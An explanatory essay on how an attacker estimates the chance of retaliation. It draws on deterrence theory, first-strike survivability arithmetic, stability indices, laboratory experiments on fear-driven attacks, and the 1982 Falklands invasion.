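# How an attacker predicts retaliation before choosing to attack

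## What an attacker must estimate before striking

Deterrence means keeping someone from attacking by making them expect to lose more than they would gain. *Deterrence Theory* (Quackenbush, 2010) dates most of the scholarship to between about 1960 and 1990, when the worry was nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The same reasoning applies to any conflict in which the injured side can hit back, such as one over a hacked network, a new tariff or a medieval ruler's robbery of foreign merchants. Theorists usually take the perspective of whoever makes the threat. For the attacker, deterrence is a forecasting problem. Before harming a target, the attacker has to guess whether the target will retaliate, meaning do harm in return.

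In its barest form the decision needs three numbers. An attack brings the attacker a gain B if it goes unpunished and a loss C if retaliation follows, and R is the probability of retaliation. If doing nothing is worth zero, an attack pays on average when (1 − R)B − RC > 0, which rearranges to

R < B / (B + C).

Suppose B is 2 and C is 8 (these numbers, like most of those below, are invented to show the arithmetic). The threshold is 2/10, or 0.2. If R is 0.1, the attack is worth +1 on average, and if R is 0.3, it is worth −1. So the attacker only needs to know whether R is above or below 0.2, which is easy to tell if R is around 0.6 and very hard if R is close to 0.2.

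Putting the value of doing nothing at zero is a bigger assumption than it looks. An attacker that expects to lose some amount D by holding back will accept more risk, and the condition becomes R < (B + D)/(B + C). With D at 3, the threshold in the example jumps from 0.2 to 0.5. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, worked out the nuclear version while at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A government that waits runs some risk that the enemy will strike first, and Ellsberg asked how high that risk must be before striking looks better than waiting. The answer, which he called the critical risk, is

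(value of no war − value of striking first) / (value of no war − value of being struck first).

If those three outcomes are worth 0, −50 and −100, the critical risk is 0.5. Ellsberg's risk is the chance of being hit first, not R. If the enemy's weapons are so exposed that striking first is worth −20 instead of −50, the critical risk falls to 0.2. A government that sees a moderate chance of being hit first would then attack, even though it expects to end up worse off than under peace. Ellsberg's example was a plan to station fixed, unprotected American missiles in Europe. The missiles would have added little to the retaliation the Soviet Union would face if it attacked, but a good deal to what it stood to lose by waiting.

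### Taking the probability apart

R is hard to guess whole. Quackenbush gives the standard list of what a would-be attacker has to believe: that the target has an effective military capability, that it could impose unacceptable costs, and that it would carry out the threat. The list suits two states glaring at each other across a border, where nobody doubts who fired and neither needs permission to fire back. In other settings more has to go right for the target. Its means of retaliation must survive the attack. It must trace the attack to the attacker, often from noisy evidence. It must be willing to respond, perhaps for the sake of its reputation. And any partners whose help it needs must agree, which may take a vote. R is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

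R = P(means survive) × P(traces the attack) × P(is willing) × P(partners agree)

With 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, R is about 0.30, so retaliation happens less than a third of the time even though each step is more likely than not. That is still above 0.2, so an attacker with the payoffs above should not attack. If it can hide its involvement well enough to cut the second factor from 0.8 to 0.5, R drops to 0.19 and attacking becomes slightly better than holding back. With the original factors, if the target can act without partners, the last factor drops out and R rises to about 0.50.

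The four probabilities must be conditional because they can depend on one another. A government that is only fairly sure who attacked it may also be less willing to retaliate, and its allies may want stronger proof than it does. The third factor therefore has to be the target's willingness to retaliate given the evidence it would actually have. Multiplying four probabilities estimated as if they were independent can make R badly wrong.

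Small errors also compound when they are all in the same direction. An attacker that underestimates each factor by ten percentage points gets 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.17, and expects the attack to be profitable. The true figure is 0.30, at which the attack loses about 1 on average.

The chain leaves out two things, the first of which is severity. Retaliation can be anything from a protest with a small sanction to a war, and a single C averages over both. C and R are also not independent, because a more severe threat can be harder to believe. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) observed that a threat is too large only if its size makes it less credible. Suppose the target multiplies the threatened loss by ten, from 8 to 80, and the attacker's estimate of its willingness to retaliate falls from 0.7 to 0.05. The threshold falls to 2/82, or about 0.024, but R falls to about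 0.022, so the attack that the smaller threat prevented becomes worthwhile. Schelling suggested dividing threats into smaller ones. For example, a donor that threatens to cut aid a little for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe than one that threatens to end the programme, and the first few cuts show that the rest will follow.

The second omission is the information an attack reveals. The target and any observers learn something about the attacker's methods and intentions, and they change their defences and their opinion of the attacker in response. The attack therefore changes the probabilities on which the decision to strike was based.

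### Punishment and denial

The deterrence described so far is deterrence by punishment, which threatens the attacker with retaliation even if the attack succeeds. A target can also deter by denial, making the attack less likely to succeed. Yamashita connects this distinction with Snyder's work on deterrence in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. In *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, Nakao (2019) models a defender that divides its military resources between denial, which disrupts the aggressor's forces and raises the chance of stopping them, and punishment, which damages the aggressor's civilian wealth and raises its costs.

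Denial reduces B in the attack condition. If the attack succeeds half the time and brings nothing when it fails, the expected gain falls from 2 to 1 and the threshold from 0.2 to 0.11. Doubling C to 16 would lower the threshold by the same amount. But denial has the advantage that it can work even when R is zero, provided that attacking costs something, which the equation doesn't show.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, describe a case of this kind, in which nobody hits back at all. (In a Stackelberg model one side commits first and the other responds after seeing the commitment.) The owner of an AI system pays for testing, which finds flaws at a rate m, and for incident response, which repairs a compromised system at a rate μ. The attacker sees both and decides how much effort to put into finding a flaw first. The flaw is worth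 v to it for each unit of time it stays open, a unit of effort finds flaws at a rate r, and that unit costs c. The first bit of effort is worth making only if vr/(mμ) is greater than c. So the attacker gives up once

m × μ ≥ vr / c.

In the illustration, v is 4 and the other two parameters are 1, so the product of m and μ must reach 4 to deter the attacker. When m and μ are both 1, the attacker gets in on half of its attempts. Doubling both brings the product to 4, and the attacker stops trying.

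Stopping the attacker altogether may not be worth the cost to the owner. For one set of prices in the model, the owner's best choice lets the attacker succeed a third of the time. That defence costs about 3.0 units, including the damage from successful attacks, while the cheapest defence that would stop the attacker altogether costs about 3.4. Majumdar and Chavan did not fit these numbers to data on real attacks, but the logic does not depend on them. An attacker who finds a gap in the defences therefore cannot infer that the owner is careless.

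### Threats that are costly to carry out

Most of the theoretical argument has been about willingness, the third factor in the chain. In the simplest model, the attacker chooses whether to attack, and if it does, the target chooses whether to concede or retaliate.

| Outcome | Attacker | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, target concedes | 2 | −3 |
| Attack, target retaliates | −8 | −10 |

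Game theorists solve a tree like this by backward induction. They start with the last choice, work out what that player would do, and then step back to the choice before it. After an attack, the target loses 3 by conceding or 10 by retaliating, so it concedes. The attacker foresees this and attacks, because attacking yields 2 and not attacking yields 0.

Another pair of strategies also looks stable. The target plans to retaliate, and the attacker believes it and stays away. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither gains by changing its own plan while the other keeps to theirs. The attacker would get −8 instead of 0, and the target's payoff would stay the same because it never has to act on its plan. But the equilibrium depends on a threat that the target would not want to carry out if attacked. To rule out such cases, the economist Reinhard Selten required players to choose rationally at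 every decision point, including those that play never reaches. Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* builds a theory of deterrence on this requirement. In a game like this one, where everyone knows the payoffs, an equilibrium that meets the requirement is called subgame perfect, and the only one here is attack followed by concession.

The prediction reverses if retaliating lowers the target's payoff by 2 instead of 10. The target then prefers retaliating to conceding, so its threat is credible and the attacker does not attack.

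A target can try to change the original payoffs or the attacker's beliefs about them. Schelling suggested staking one's reputation on the threat, or delegating it to an agent who is paid to carry it out. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists four techniques: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, leaving the threatened party unsure what would be rational, and appearing (or being) irrational. Bernard Brodie, an early nuclear strategist, wrote in 1959 that the enemy must expect "vindictive and irrational" behaviour in reply to an attack. Zagare (2023) thinks this exposes an inconsistency, since players are then rational when being deterred but irrational when deterring others.

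Schelling's other solution was the threat that leaves something to chance. Even if the target would never choose full retaliation, it could take a step that forces the attacker to withdraw and carries a 20% risk of the war in the bottom row. The target loses 2 on average by taking that step, which is better than conceding, so the threat is rational to carry out. The attacker's average payoff would be −1.6, so it doesn't attack. Quackenbush is unconvinced, because the argument depends on wars that begin by accident and the favourite example is the First World War. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who examined the records of the July 1914 crisis and found very little sign that events slipped out of control. This is a good objection to the example but a weaker one to the theory, which requires only that leaders fear an accident.

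The prediction also depends on how many moves the model includes. Zagare adds a third move, in which an attacker that meets resistance can back down or press on. If open conflict is the worst outcome for both sides, the attacker would back down. The target knows this and would resist, so the attacker never makes its demand. Deterrence works here even though the target would rather concede than fight. An attacker therefore has to predict whether it would press on itself, as well as whether the target would resist.

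### Solving the game or forecasting the opponent

The target's willingness is either 0 or 1 in the two-move tree, but it was 0.7 in the chain because the attacker did not know the numbers in the right-hand column. There are two main ways to deal with that ignorance.

One approach is to solve for an equilibrium. The modeller lets the target be one of several types, only some of which would retaliate, assumes that both sides know the odds of each type, and finds strategies that are best replies to one another. The other approach is adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks introduced in 2009. As *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) explains, this method solves the problem for only one player and does not look for an equilibrium. The analyst models the opponent's decision as the opponent would see it, puts probability distributions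 on everything unknown, and calculates how likely the opponent is to choose each action.

Analysts mostly use this kind of simulation to help defenders predict attackers, but an attacker can use it just as well to predict a target's response. Suppose the attacker thinks the target would suffer a loss of 0 to 10 if it left the attack unanswered and 1 to 5 if it retaliated, with all values in each range equally likely. The attacker draws a value from each range, checks whether retaliation gives the target the smaller loss, and repeats this a few thousand times. Retaliation does so in about 70% of the draws, so the attacker estimates its probability at 0.7. If the attacker had instead applied backward induction to its best guesses, 5 and 3, it would have predicted retaliation with certainty. With a first guess of 2.9 instead of 5, it would have ruled retaliation out.

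Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, separate three kinds of uncertainty in forecasting an opponent's response. Chance affects the outcome even when both sides' choices are known. The opponent's aims, beliefs and resources are also uncertain. Finally, the analyst may not know how the opponent makes decisions, such as whether it solves for an equilibrium or follows a habit.

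Level-k reasoning is one way to model how a target will choose its response. A level-0 player does not think strategically. A level-1 player picks the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player picks the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. A level-1 attacker would treat the target's response as a habit and estimate it from the record. If the target answered 3 of the last 10 provocations, and the attacker starts from an even prior worth two observations, its estimate is 4/12, or 0.33. A level-2 attacker would assume that the target also makes forecasts. The target may expect more attacks unless it hits back, in which case the record understates the chance of retaliation. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely went beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. An attacker can also mispredict the response by assuming that the target reasons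 at a higher level than it does.

Equilibrium analysis exposes threats that their makers would not carry out, and it keeps the attacker from assuming that the target is a fool. But it relies on a strong assumption about shared knowledge, which Banks and colleagues consider unrealistic where adversaries hide what they want and believe. Games can also have several equilibria, with no way to tell which one the opponent has in mind. Adversarial risk analysis drops the assumption of shared knowledge and can combine several theories of how the opponent thinks, but the analyst has to supply the probability distributions this requires. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) warns that the models grow exponentially, and that the opponent's decision process, which the analyst must also assess, is typically just as large.

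The two methods differ less than their advocates sometimes suggest. Banks and colleagues show that both recommend the same action when one side moves first and the other replies after seeing the move, provided both methods use the same odds for each type of opponent. An attacker weighing retaliation is in this situation. The remaining dispute is over where the odds come from.

*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence on whether breaking an opponent's decision into parts improves the forecast. In April 2019, 96 people in a laboratory in Spain were asked about three possible events in the next 30 days. One was whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election, and the others concerned a cannabis drink from Coca-Cola and the tennis player Rafael Nadal's schedule. Participants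 first estimated the probability of each event directly. Then they estimated how likely success would have to be before the decision-maker would act, and how likely it actually was. About 64% of them contradicted themselves at least once, for instance by calling an election unlikely while putting May's chances of success above the level at which they thought she would call one.

The researchers then rebuilt each forecast from the two parts. Under strict maximisation, someone who thought May needed a 60% chance of winning but had only 50% gets a forecast of zero. A softer rule divides 0.5 by the sum of 0.5 and 0.6, which gives 0.45. Strict maximisation did worse than people's direct guesses, because a forecast of 0 or 1 scores very badly when it is wrong. Three softer rules, including adversarial risk analysis, did better than direct guesses. Part of that gain came from hedging, since the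 adversarial risk rule pulled the forecasts of people who knew little towards 50%.

Three events, none hostile, are weak evidence about war or sabotage, and even the better methods were not good. The Brier score measures squared error, so lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. About half of the rebuilt forecasts scored worse than 0.25. Averaging only the forecasts from participants who had been consistent on all three questions lowered the score to 0.194.

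## A nuclear first strike: how much of the enemy's force would survive

A government thinking of attacking another nuclear power must first estimate how many of the target's weapons would still work afterwards. In the 1950s most Western writers thought the number hardly mattered, because even a few surviving hydrogen bombs could do so much damage that nobody sane would start such a war. The journalist Richard Rovere argued that even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Soviet attack would still be folly.

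Albert Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, pointed out that the example assumes the ten bombs would arrive. If each bomber were at a separate base, in a shelter that could survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, the Soviet Union would have a thousand warheads for each shelter. Wohlstetter put a bomber's chance of surviving at about one in a million.

Wohlstetter had first worked on the problem at RAND in the early 1950s, when he studied where the Air Force should keep its bombers. Bases near the Soviet Union shortened the flight, but Soviet forces could deliver perhaps 50 to 100 times as much explosive power against them as against targets at intercontinental range. The Air Force brought many of the bombers home and kept the overseas bases mainly for refuelling.

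By the same reasoning, matching the enemy's number of weapons does not by itself make a country safe. One old atomic bomb can destroy a whole airfield of modern jets. Deterrence depends on the force that can still strike after an attack, and a peacetime count of weapons is a poor guide to that force's size.

### Six hurdles

Wohlstetter listed six things a retaliatory force must do. It must operate through years of peace at an affordable cost and without accidents. It must survive the attack. Someone must then decide to retaliate and get the order to the forces. The weapons must have the range to reach enemy territory, get past its fighters and missile defences, and destroy targets that may be in shelters. A force that fails at any one of these doesn't retaliate.

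A weapon that does well against one obstacle to retaliation often does badly against another. Submarines survive because the enemy can't find them, but getting an order to them is hard. Small missiles are easy to move or scatter, but they can carry fewer decoys. Keeping armed bombers in the air protects them from an attack on their bases, but it is very expensive and raises the risk of accidents. Wohlstetter found that the average American bomber flew 31 hours a month, or about 4% of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs. Many people had believed that a third of the bombers were always airborne.

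Buying more unprotected bombers doesn't help much either. A squadron of heavy bombers cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and a single Soviet missile costing perhaps $16 million might destroy it. Even allowing for missiles that fail or miss, the attacker would spend about a tenth of what the defender did.

The most visible American response to Soviet rockets was to put Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, an exposed deployment like the one in Ellsberg's example. Wohlstetter thought this response reflected a confusion between matching the enemy and being able to retaliate. Firing the missiles might also require the agreement of two governments. Leaders could send up bombers on an uncertain warning because bombers can turn back, but they would wait for better evidence before launching missiles, which can't be reliably recalled.

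Wohlstetter was writing for the target, but much of the paper is about how the attacker would see the problem. Western analysts tended to assume that Soviet bombers would come in a mass over the Arctic, through the American radar line. Wohlstetter called such plans "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies". He also warned against relying on the attacker's uncertainty to protect the target, because the attacker picks the day, can study the target's weaknesses for years, and knows the number of its own missiles even if the target doesn't. This argument is more convincing about the target's forces than about the attacker's own. No country has ever fired hundreds of nuclear missiles at once, so an attacker would also have to guess how its own weapons would perform.

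### Counting the survivors

Suppose the target has 100 launchers with one weapon each, and the attacker knows where they all are and aims two warheads at each. If each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying its launcher, a launcher survives only when both warheads fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. On average, 4 of the 100 survive. Halving the kill probability to 0.4 raises a launcher's chance of survival to 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, so an average of 36 survive, nine times as many.

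Gregory Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, a study from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, uses the general form. With N launchers, r warheads aimed at each, and a kill probability of p,

survivors = N × (1 − p)^r.

Returns fall quickly as the attacker adds warheads. If the enemy has 100 launchers and p, the chance that one warhead destroys its target, is 0.8, the first hundred warheads destroy 80 launchers on average, the second hundred 16 and the third hundred about 3.

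The surviving weapons must still clear Wohlstetter's other hurdles. If the order to fire reaches 80% of them and 70% of those get through the defences, the 4 survivors deliver an average of 2.2 weapons, and the 36 deliver about 20. Even with an average of 2.2, there is about a 10% chance that no weapon is delivered. Each of the original 100 launchers has a 0.04 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.0224, chance of delivering its weapon, so if they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9776^100. At the lower kill probability, the chance of no retaliation is practically zero.

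The formula also shows that a first strike can leave the target nearly helpless even when the two sides start with equal forces. If each side has 100 launchers with three warheads apiece and p is 0.8, the attacker can fire two warheads at each launcher and keep 100 of its 300, while the target is left with about 12 warheads. If each launcher carries only one warhead, the attacker must use all 100 to hit every launcher once, and the target still has about 20 left. Canavan likewise found that stability increases as the number of warheads per missile falls.

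The calculation so far assumes that each warhead and each launcher fails independently, but real failures often have a common cause. Suppose the 80% for communications means an 80% chance that the order reaches everyone and a 20% chance that it reaches no one because the command centre has been destroyed. With 36 survivors, the average number of delivered weapons is still 20, but the chance of no retaliation at all rises from practically zero to 20%.

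Shared faults in the attacker's weapons favour the target. Suppose the attacker's 0.8 is an average over two possibilities. There is a four-in-five chance that the guidance works as designed and the kill probability is 0.95, and a one-in-five chance that a flaw undetected in testing cuts it to 0.2 for every warhead. Then either almost no launchers survive or 64 do, and the average is 13 instead of 4. An attacker that is unsure of p and puts its best estimate into the formula will always underestimate the average number of survivors. Here it would also miss the one-in-five chance of a disastrous failure that leaves 64 launchers.

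The target may also fire before the warheads land. If it launches on warning, the warheads hit empty silos and their accuracy hardly matters. Even a 10% chance that all 100 launchers fire in time raises the average number of surviving weapons from 4 to 13.6 (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 4). The attacker then has to predict a decision that a few people will make in minutes. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system showed five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer monitoring it, decided it was a false alarm and didn't pass the warning on. He later called the decision a guess, as Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) recount in *Arms Races and Conflict*. A policy of launching on warning makes a force much harder to destroy, but it can start a war by mistake.

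All these figures assume that the attacked government would be willing to fire its surviving weapons. An attacker can misjudge an enemy's willingness to retaliate, as Argentina did when it seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982.

### Striking first compared with waiting

An attacker can't decide whether to strike from the number of surviving enemy weapons alone, because waiting is also risky, as in Ellsberg's calculation. Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general who worked at RAND, recalls in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008), that American planners usually left that risk out. Kent wanted to compare how badly a country would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it struck second.

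In 1989 Kent and David Thaler turned this comparison into an index of first-strike stability. For each side they defined

cost = own damage + 0.3 × (1 − enemy's damage),

where damage is the fraction of a country's population, industry and other valued assets that it loses. If both sides lose 70%, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. They then worked out the cost to each side of striking first (C1) and of going second (C2), and multiplied the ratios:

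index = (C1/C2 for the United States) × (C1/C2 for the Soviet Union).

An index of 1 means that neither side gains by going first. It falls to 0 if either side can strike first without any loss to itself.

Suppose the two forces are alike, and whoever strikes first loses 50% and destroys 90%. Then C1 is 0.53, C2 is 1.05, each ratio is about 0.50 and the index is 0.25. If the forces are harder to destroy, so that the first striker loses 80%, C1 rises to 0.83, C2 falls to 0.96 and the index is 0.75.

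Kent and Thaler found the real forces of the time fairly stable. Some other results were less welcome to supporters of arms control. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, had already concluded that cutting the number of weapons alone does little for stability and may reduce it. A country with fewer submarines, for example, has fewer at sea unless it keeps a larger share of them there. Putting forces on alert raises the index, because it makes them harder to destroy. Even cheating on a treaty could improve stability if each side knew that the other had extra weapons but not where they were, though Kent and Thaler decided not to emphasise that finding.

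The claim about alerts covers only hardware. An alert also looks like preparation for an attack, and frightened leaders might respond as if it were. Kent left such reactions out because he didn't think anyone could quantify them.

Missile defences can make striking first more attractive. Kent and his colleague Randall DeValk gave an example in which the United States has 5,000 missile warheads and the Soviet Union can intercept 3,800. If the United States fires everything first, 1,200 get through. If the Soviet Union attacks first, it leaves the United States with 3,800 warheads and can intercept them all. Kent called this "conditional survival" because the Soviet Union survives only if it attacks first. Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that nationwide defences on either side would generally erode stability.

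The index can be high even when an attack would be profitable. If only one side had a near-perfect defence, it would suffer little whether it struck first or second, and the other would suffer terribly either way. Both ratios would be close to 1, so the index would indicate a stable situation. The index measures the pressure to strike first, but not what the protected side could gain by attacking, which is B in the attack condition.

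### What the attacker is supposed to want

A related cost function goes straight from the number of weapons to the cost. In *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* (Canavan, 2001), the cost of striking first is

C1 = (1 − e^(−kS′) + L·e^(−k′F)) / (1 + L).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S′ | weapons the target fires back at sites the attacker values |
| F | weapons the attacker fires at sites the target values, after setting some aside to hit the target's missiles |
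| k | 1 divided by the approximate number of sites the attacker values |
| k′ | 1 divided by the approximate number of sites the target values |
| L | how much the attacker cares about damaging the target, relative to avoiding damage to itself |
| e | the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718 |

The first part, 1 − e^(−kS′), is roughly the share of its own sites that the attacker loses. The term e^(−k′F) is the share of the target's sites left standing, which counts as a cost because the attacker wanted to destroy them. Both curves flatten as the number of weapons grows, and dividing by 1 + L keeps the total between 0 and 1. The cost of going second, C2, has the same form, with the enemy's first strike F′ in place of S′ and one's own surviving weapons S in place of F.

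Suppose each side has 100 launchers with three warheads each and 100 valued sites, and L is 0.3. This example ignores losses in communication and penetration. With a kill probability of 0.8, the attacker keeps 100 warheads and faces 12 in return. C1 is then 0.17 and C2 is 0.69, so striking first is far better than going second. With a kill probability of 0.4, the attacker faces 108 warheads in return. C1 is then 0.59 and C2 is 0.56, so going first no longer has an advantage.

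These numbers depend on what the attacker values. Canavan admits that the basis for adding the two kinds of damage is weak, since they fall on different countries, but defends doing so on the grounds that the results are plausible and don't depend much on L. The ratio C1/C2, at least, doesn't depend much on L. In the example with a kill probability of 0.8, raising L from 0.1 to 0.3 only moves the ratio from 0.21 to 0.25.

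But the choice between war and peace is much more sensitive to L. Canavan gives peace a cost of L/(1 + L), because peace leaves the enemy undamaged. With L at 0.3, that cost is 0.23, more than the 0.17 cost of striking first, so this attacker would start a war even if it were certain that the target never would. With L at 0.1, peace costs 0.09 and striking first costs 0.14, so it would hold back. The switch comes at an L of about 0.18. Kent used the same weight of 0.3 but set the cost of peace at zero, so in his version war is always worse than peace and fear is the only reason to strike. To predict an attack, an analyst has to know whether the attacker would strike only out of fear, which can't be learned from counting missiles.

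Canavan also adds uncertainty about which side would get to strike first in a crisis. In one case, with L at 0.6, the attacker's cost is 0.33 if it strikes first, 0.74 if it goes second and 0.38 if it does nothing. If it has an even chance of being first, entering the conflict has an average cost of 0.54, so it would rather do nothing. It needs about an 88% chance of being first before entering is as good as doing nothing.

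### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Two governments that both prefer peace can still end up attacking each other. Schelling wrote about the fear of being "a poor second for not going first", and compared it to an armed homeowner and an armed burglar meeting at night, when each may shoot only because the other might. In this table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

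| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −100, −20 |
| A strikes | −20, −100 | −60, −60 |

Peace is the best outcome for both. If A is sure that B will wait, A waits too. If A thinks there is a probability q that B will strike, waiting is worth −100q and striking is worth −20 − 40q, so striking is better once q is above one third.

Suppose each government thinks there is a 20% chance that the other has already decided to attack. That is below a third, so each would wait. But each must also consider that the other might strike because it fears being attacked. If this adds another 20%, the total chance of an attack, q, is 40%, and striking becomes the better choice. Both governments can reason this way, so each has good reason to fear the other.

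Survivable forces stop the spiral because striking first no longer helps much. If the payoff falls from −20 to −80 for striking first, and to −90 when both strike, a government needs to be 89% sure of an attack before it strikes. Schelling concluded that a country can benefit from being unable to destroy its enemy's weapons, because the enemy then has less reason to attack out of fear.

### Testing the fear in the laboratory

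*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) tested whether people would attack when they had nothing to gain except safety. Two players each received 1,500 yen and had 60 seconds in which either could press a button. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, cost the other player 1,000 yen and removed that player's chance to strike back. If neither pressed, both kept all their money. Almost half of the players pressed. When only one player had a working button, and so had no attack to fear, 1 out of 26 pressed, so spite explains very little of the result.

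The players who pressed may have been acting sensibly. If q is the chance that the other player presses, a player who waits loses 1,000q yen on average. A player who presses loses 100 + 450q yen on average, assuming each player is equally likely to be faster when both press. Pressing therefore loses less money when q is above about 18%, and the actual chance was well above that.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) replicated the game with 176 Japanese students and lower stakes. Players started with 1,000 yen and stood to lose 500. Only 19.3% pressed, and it made no difference whether the other player belonged to their own group, though the groups were based only on a preference for Klee or Kandinsky. With these payoffs, pressing is better only if q is above a third, so the players who pressed had overestimated the danger, and pressing cost them money on average. In the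 original game, by contrast, enough players pressed to justify the fear.

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs of players build up earnings over a series of rounds. In any round, either player could disable the other, which wiped out the victim's earnings, sharply reduced its future income and removed its ability to strike. The attacker gained no money. Abbink and colleagues report that fear still led up to 80% of players to strike, although some pairs built trust. The 80% isn't directly comparable with the one-round results, because a 10% chance of attack in each round becomes a 65% chance over ten rounds.

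The later experiment let players buy "rockets". The player with more rockets could destroy the other, but if they had equal numbers, a strike destroyed both. Giving one player a head start of half a rocket greatly increased the number of strikes. When players couldn't see each other's stocks, they struck much less often but bought about as many rockets. Trade between the players also made strikes less common. The finding about equality supports a balance of power only where equal numbers guarantee retaliation, as they did under the game's rules. Wohlstetter's main argument was that equal numbers of real weapons don't guarantee it.

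Students playing for a few dollars are a poor substitute for governments, and so are the language models that researchers have since put through simulated nuclear crises. But the one-button result is hard to dismiss, because the same kind of people, given almost the same choice, nearly stopped attacking once they had nothing to fear.

### Whether submarines and mobile launchers can stay hidden

The survival formula applies only if the attacker knows where every launcher is. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles are meant to be hard to locate. If the attacker has a 0.5 probability of locating each of the 100 launchers, and again aims two warheads, each with a kill probability of 0.8, at every launcher it finds, 52 survive instead of 4. If the probability of locating each launcher is 0.9, about 14 survive.

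Those who expect AI to expose hidden forces argue that satellites, radar and underwater sensors already collect more data than people can examine. Software that combined many weak signals might find a launcher that no single sensor would reveal, and track it until a weapon arrived. Truck-mounted missiles seem easier to find and track, because they move on land in view of satellites.

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale accepts that even a well-executed strike would probably miss some submarines and mobile launchers, and relies on missile defence to stop the missiles they fire. The United States has only 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target, which pimpale considers grossly inadequate. But AI might cut costs enough to pay for thousands more on the ground and about 100,000 in space.

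The strongest part of this argument is that detection and defence reinforce each other. Against 100 incoming warheads, 44 interceptors would stop about 24. If a first strike left only 4 warheads, each would face 11 interceptors, and the chance that any got through would be below 0.1%. This calculation strongly favours the defence because it assumes no decoys and no shared faults among the interceptors. It also counts a surviving submarine as one warhead, though one submarine can carry many. Still, a defence that could not stop a full force could matter a great deal against what remains after a first strike, as in Kent's example of conditional survival.

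Sceptics doubt that the attacker could find everything at the same time. If it has a 90% chance of locating each of ten submarines, and the chances are independent, it has only a 35% chance of finding all ten. False alarms are another obstacle. Suppose the attacker searches 10,000 patches of ocean, ten of which contain a submarine, with a detector that catches 90% of submarines and wrongly flags 1% of empty patches. It would expect about 9 real detections and 100 false ones. The target can also deploy decoys, run quieter submarines and use its own AI to work out where the attacker's sensors are weakest.

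The sceptics have the stronger case for now, at least about submarines, because the attacker needs nearly everything to work on the first attempt and can't rehearse against the real force. Past cost forecasts also give reason to doubt that interceptors will be cheap. Wohlstetter reported that the estimated cost of one missile rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957, and that forecasts were most optimistic about the weapons people knew least about. However, the chances of finding each submarine may not be independent. An advance in sensing that exposed one submarine might expose the whole fleet, in which case the chance of finding all ten would be close to 90% instead of 35%.

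If a target suspects that its submarines can be detected, even without proof, it can put its land-based missiles on higher alert and prepare to launch them on warning. An attacker that improved its sensors to reduce the number of surviving weapons could then face more of them, and a greater risk that a false alarm starts the war.

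## Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982: whether the target will fight

On 2 April 1982 Argentine troops landed on the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that Argentina claims and calls the Malvinas. A junta of the heads of the army, navy and air force ruled Argentina, with General Leopoldo Galtieri as president. Britain normally kept only 42 lightly armed marines and a part-time local force there. The landing did not damage the British fleet, and Argentina was obviously responsible, so the junta mainly had to predict whether Britain would fight. Britain did fight, and the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June, after about 900 people had died.

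Britain and Argentina both held inquiries. The British report, *Falkland Islands Review* (Franks, Barber and colleagues, 1983), draws on Cabinet papers and British intelligence, so its account of the junta's thinking is mostly inference. In Argentina, six retired officers under General Benjamín Rattenbach questioned the people who had planned the invasion. Their report appears as *Informe Final de la Comisión de Análisis y Evaluación de las responsabilidades* (Instituto de Relaciones Internacionales, 2007).

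### What the junta expected

Senior Argentine officers and officials told Rattenbach's commission that they had thought a massive British military response almost impossible, at least early in the planning. They were answering for a lost war and had a motive to call the response unforeseeable, but the plans written before the landing support their account. According to the Rattenbach report, the campaign plan called for the landing force to leave after five days and made no provision for defending the islands against a British fleet. The aim was to occupy the islands in order to negotiate. However, the small team that drew up the plans warned the junta that Britain might react.

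The evidence about the United States is thinner. On 23 March the Military Committee (1982), in which the three commanders met, resolved to seek understandings with Washington and get its help over the islands in return. This shows that the junta wanted American support, and it is a plausible inference that the junta counted on it. Franks and colleagues thought it likely that Argentina expected the United States not to actively oppose an invasion. James Lockhart points out in *New Revelations from Argentina's Falklands Campaign*, published by War on the Rocks, that the Reagan administration had been courting the junta as an anticommunist ally in Central America.

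Late on 1 April the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told the Argentine ambassador that the United States would side with Britain in a war. President Reagan telephoned Galtieri and said that Britain would treat an invasion as grounds for war. By then the Argentine fleet had been at sea for days, and the junta went ahead.

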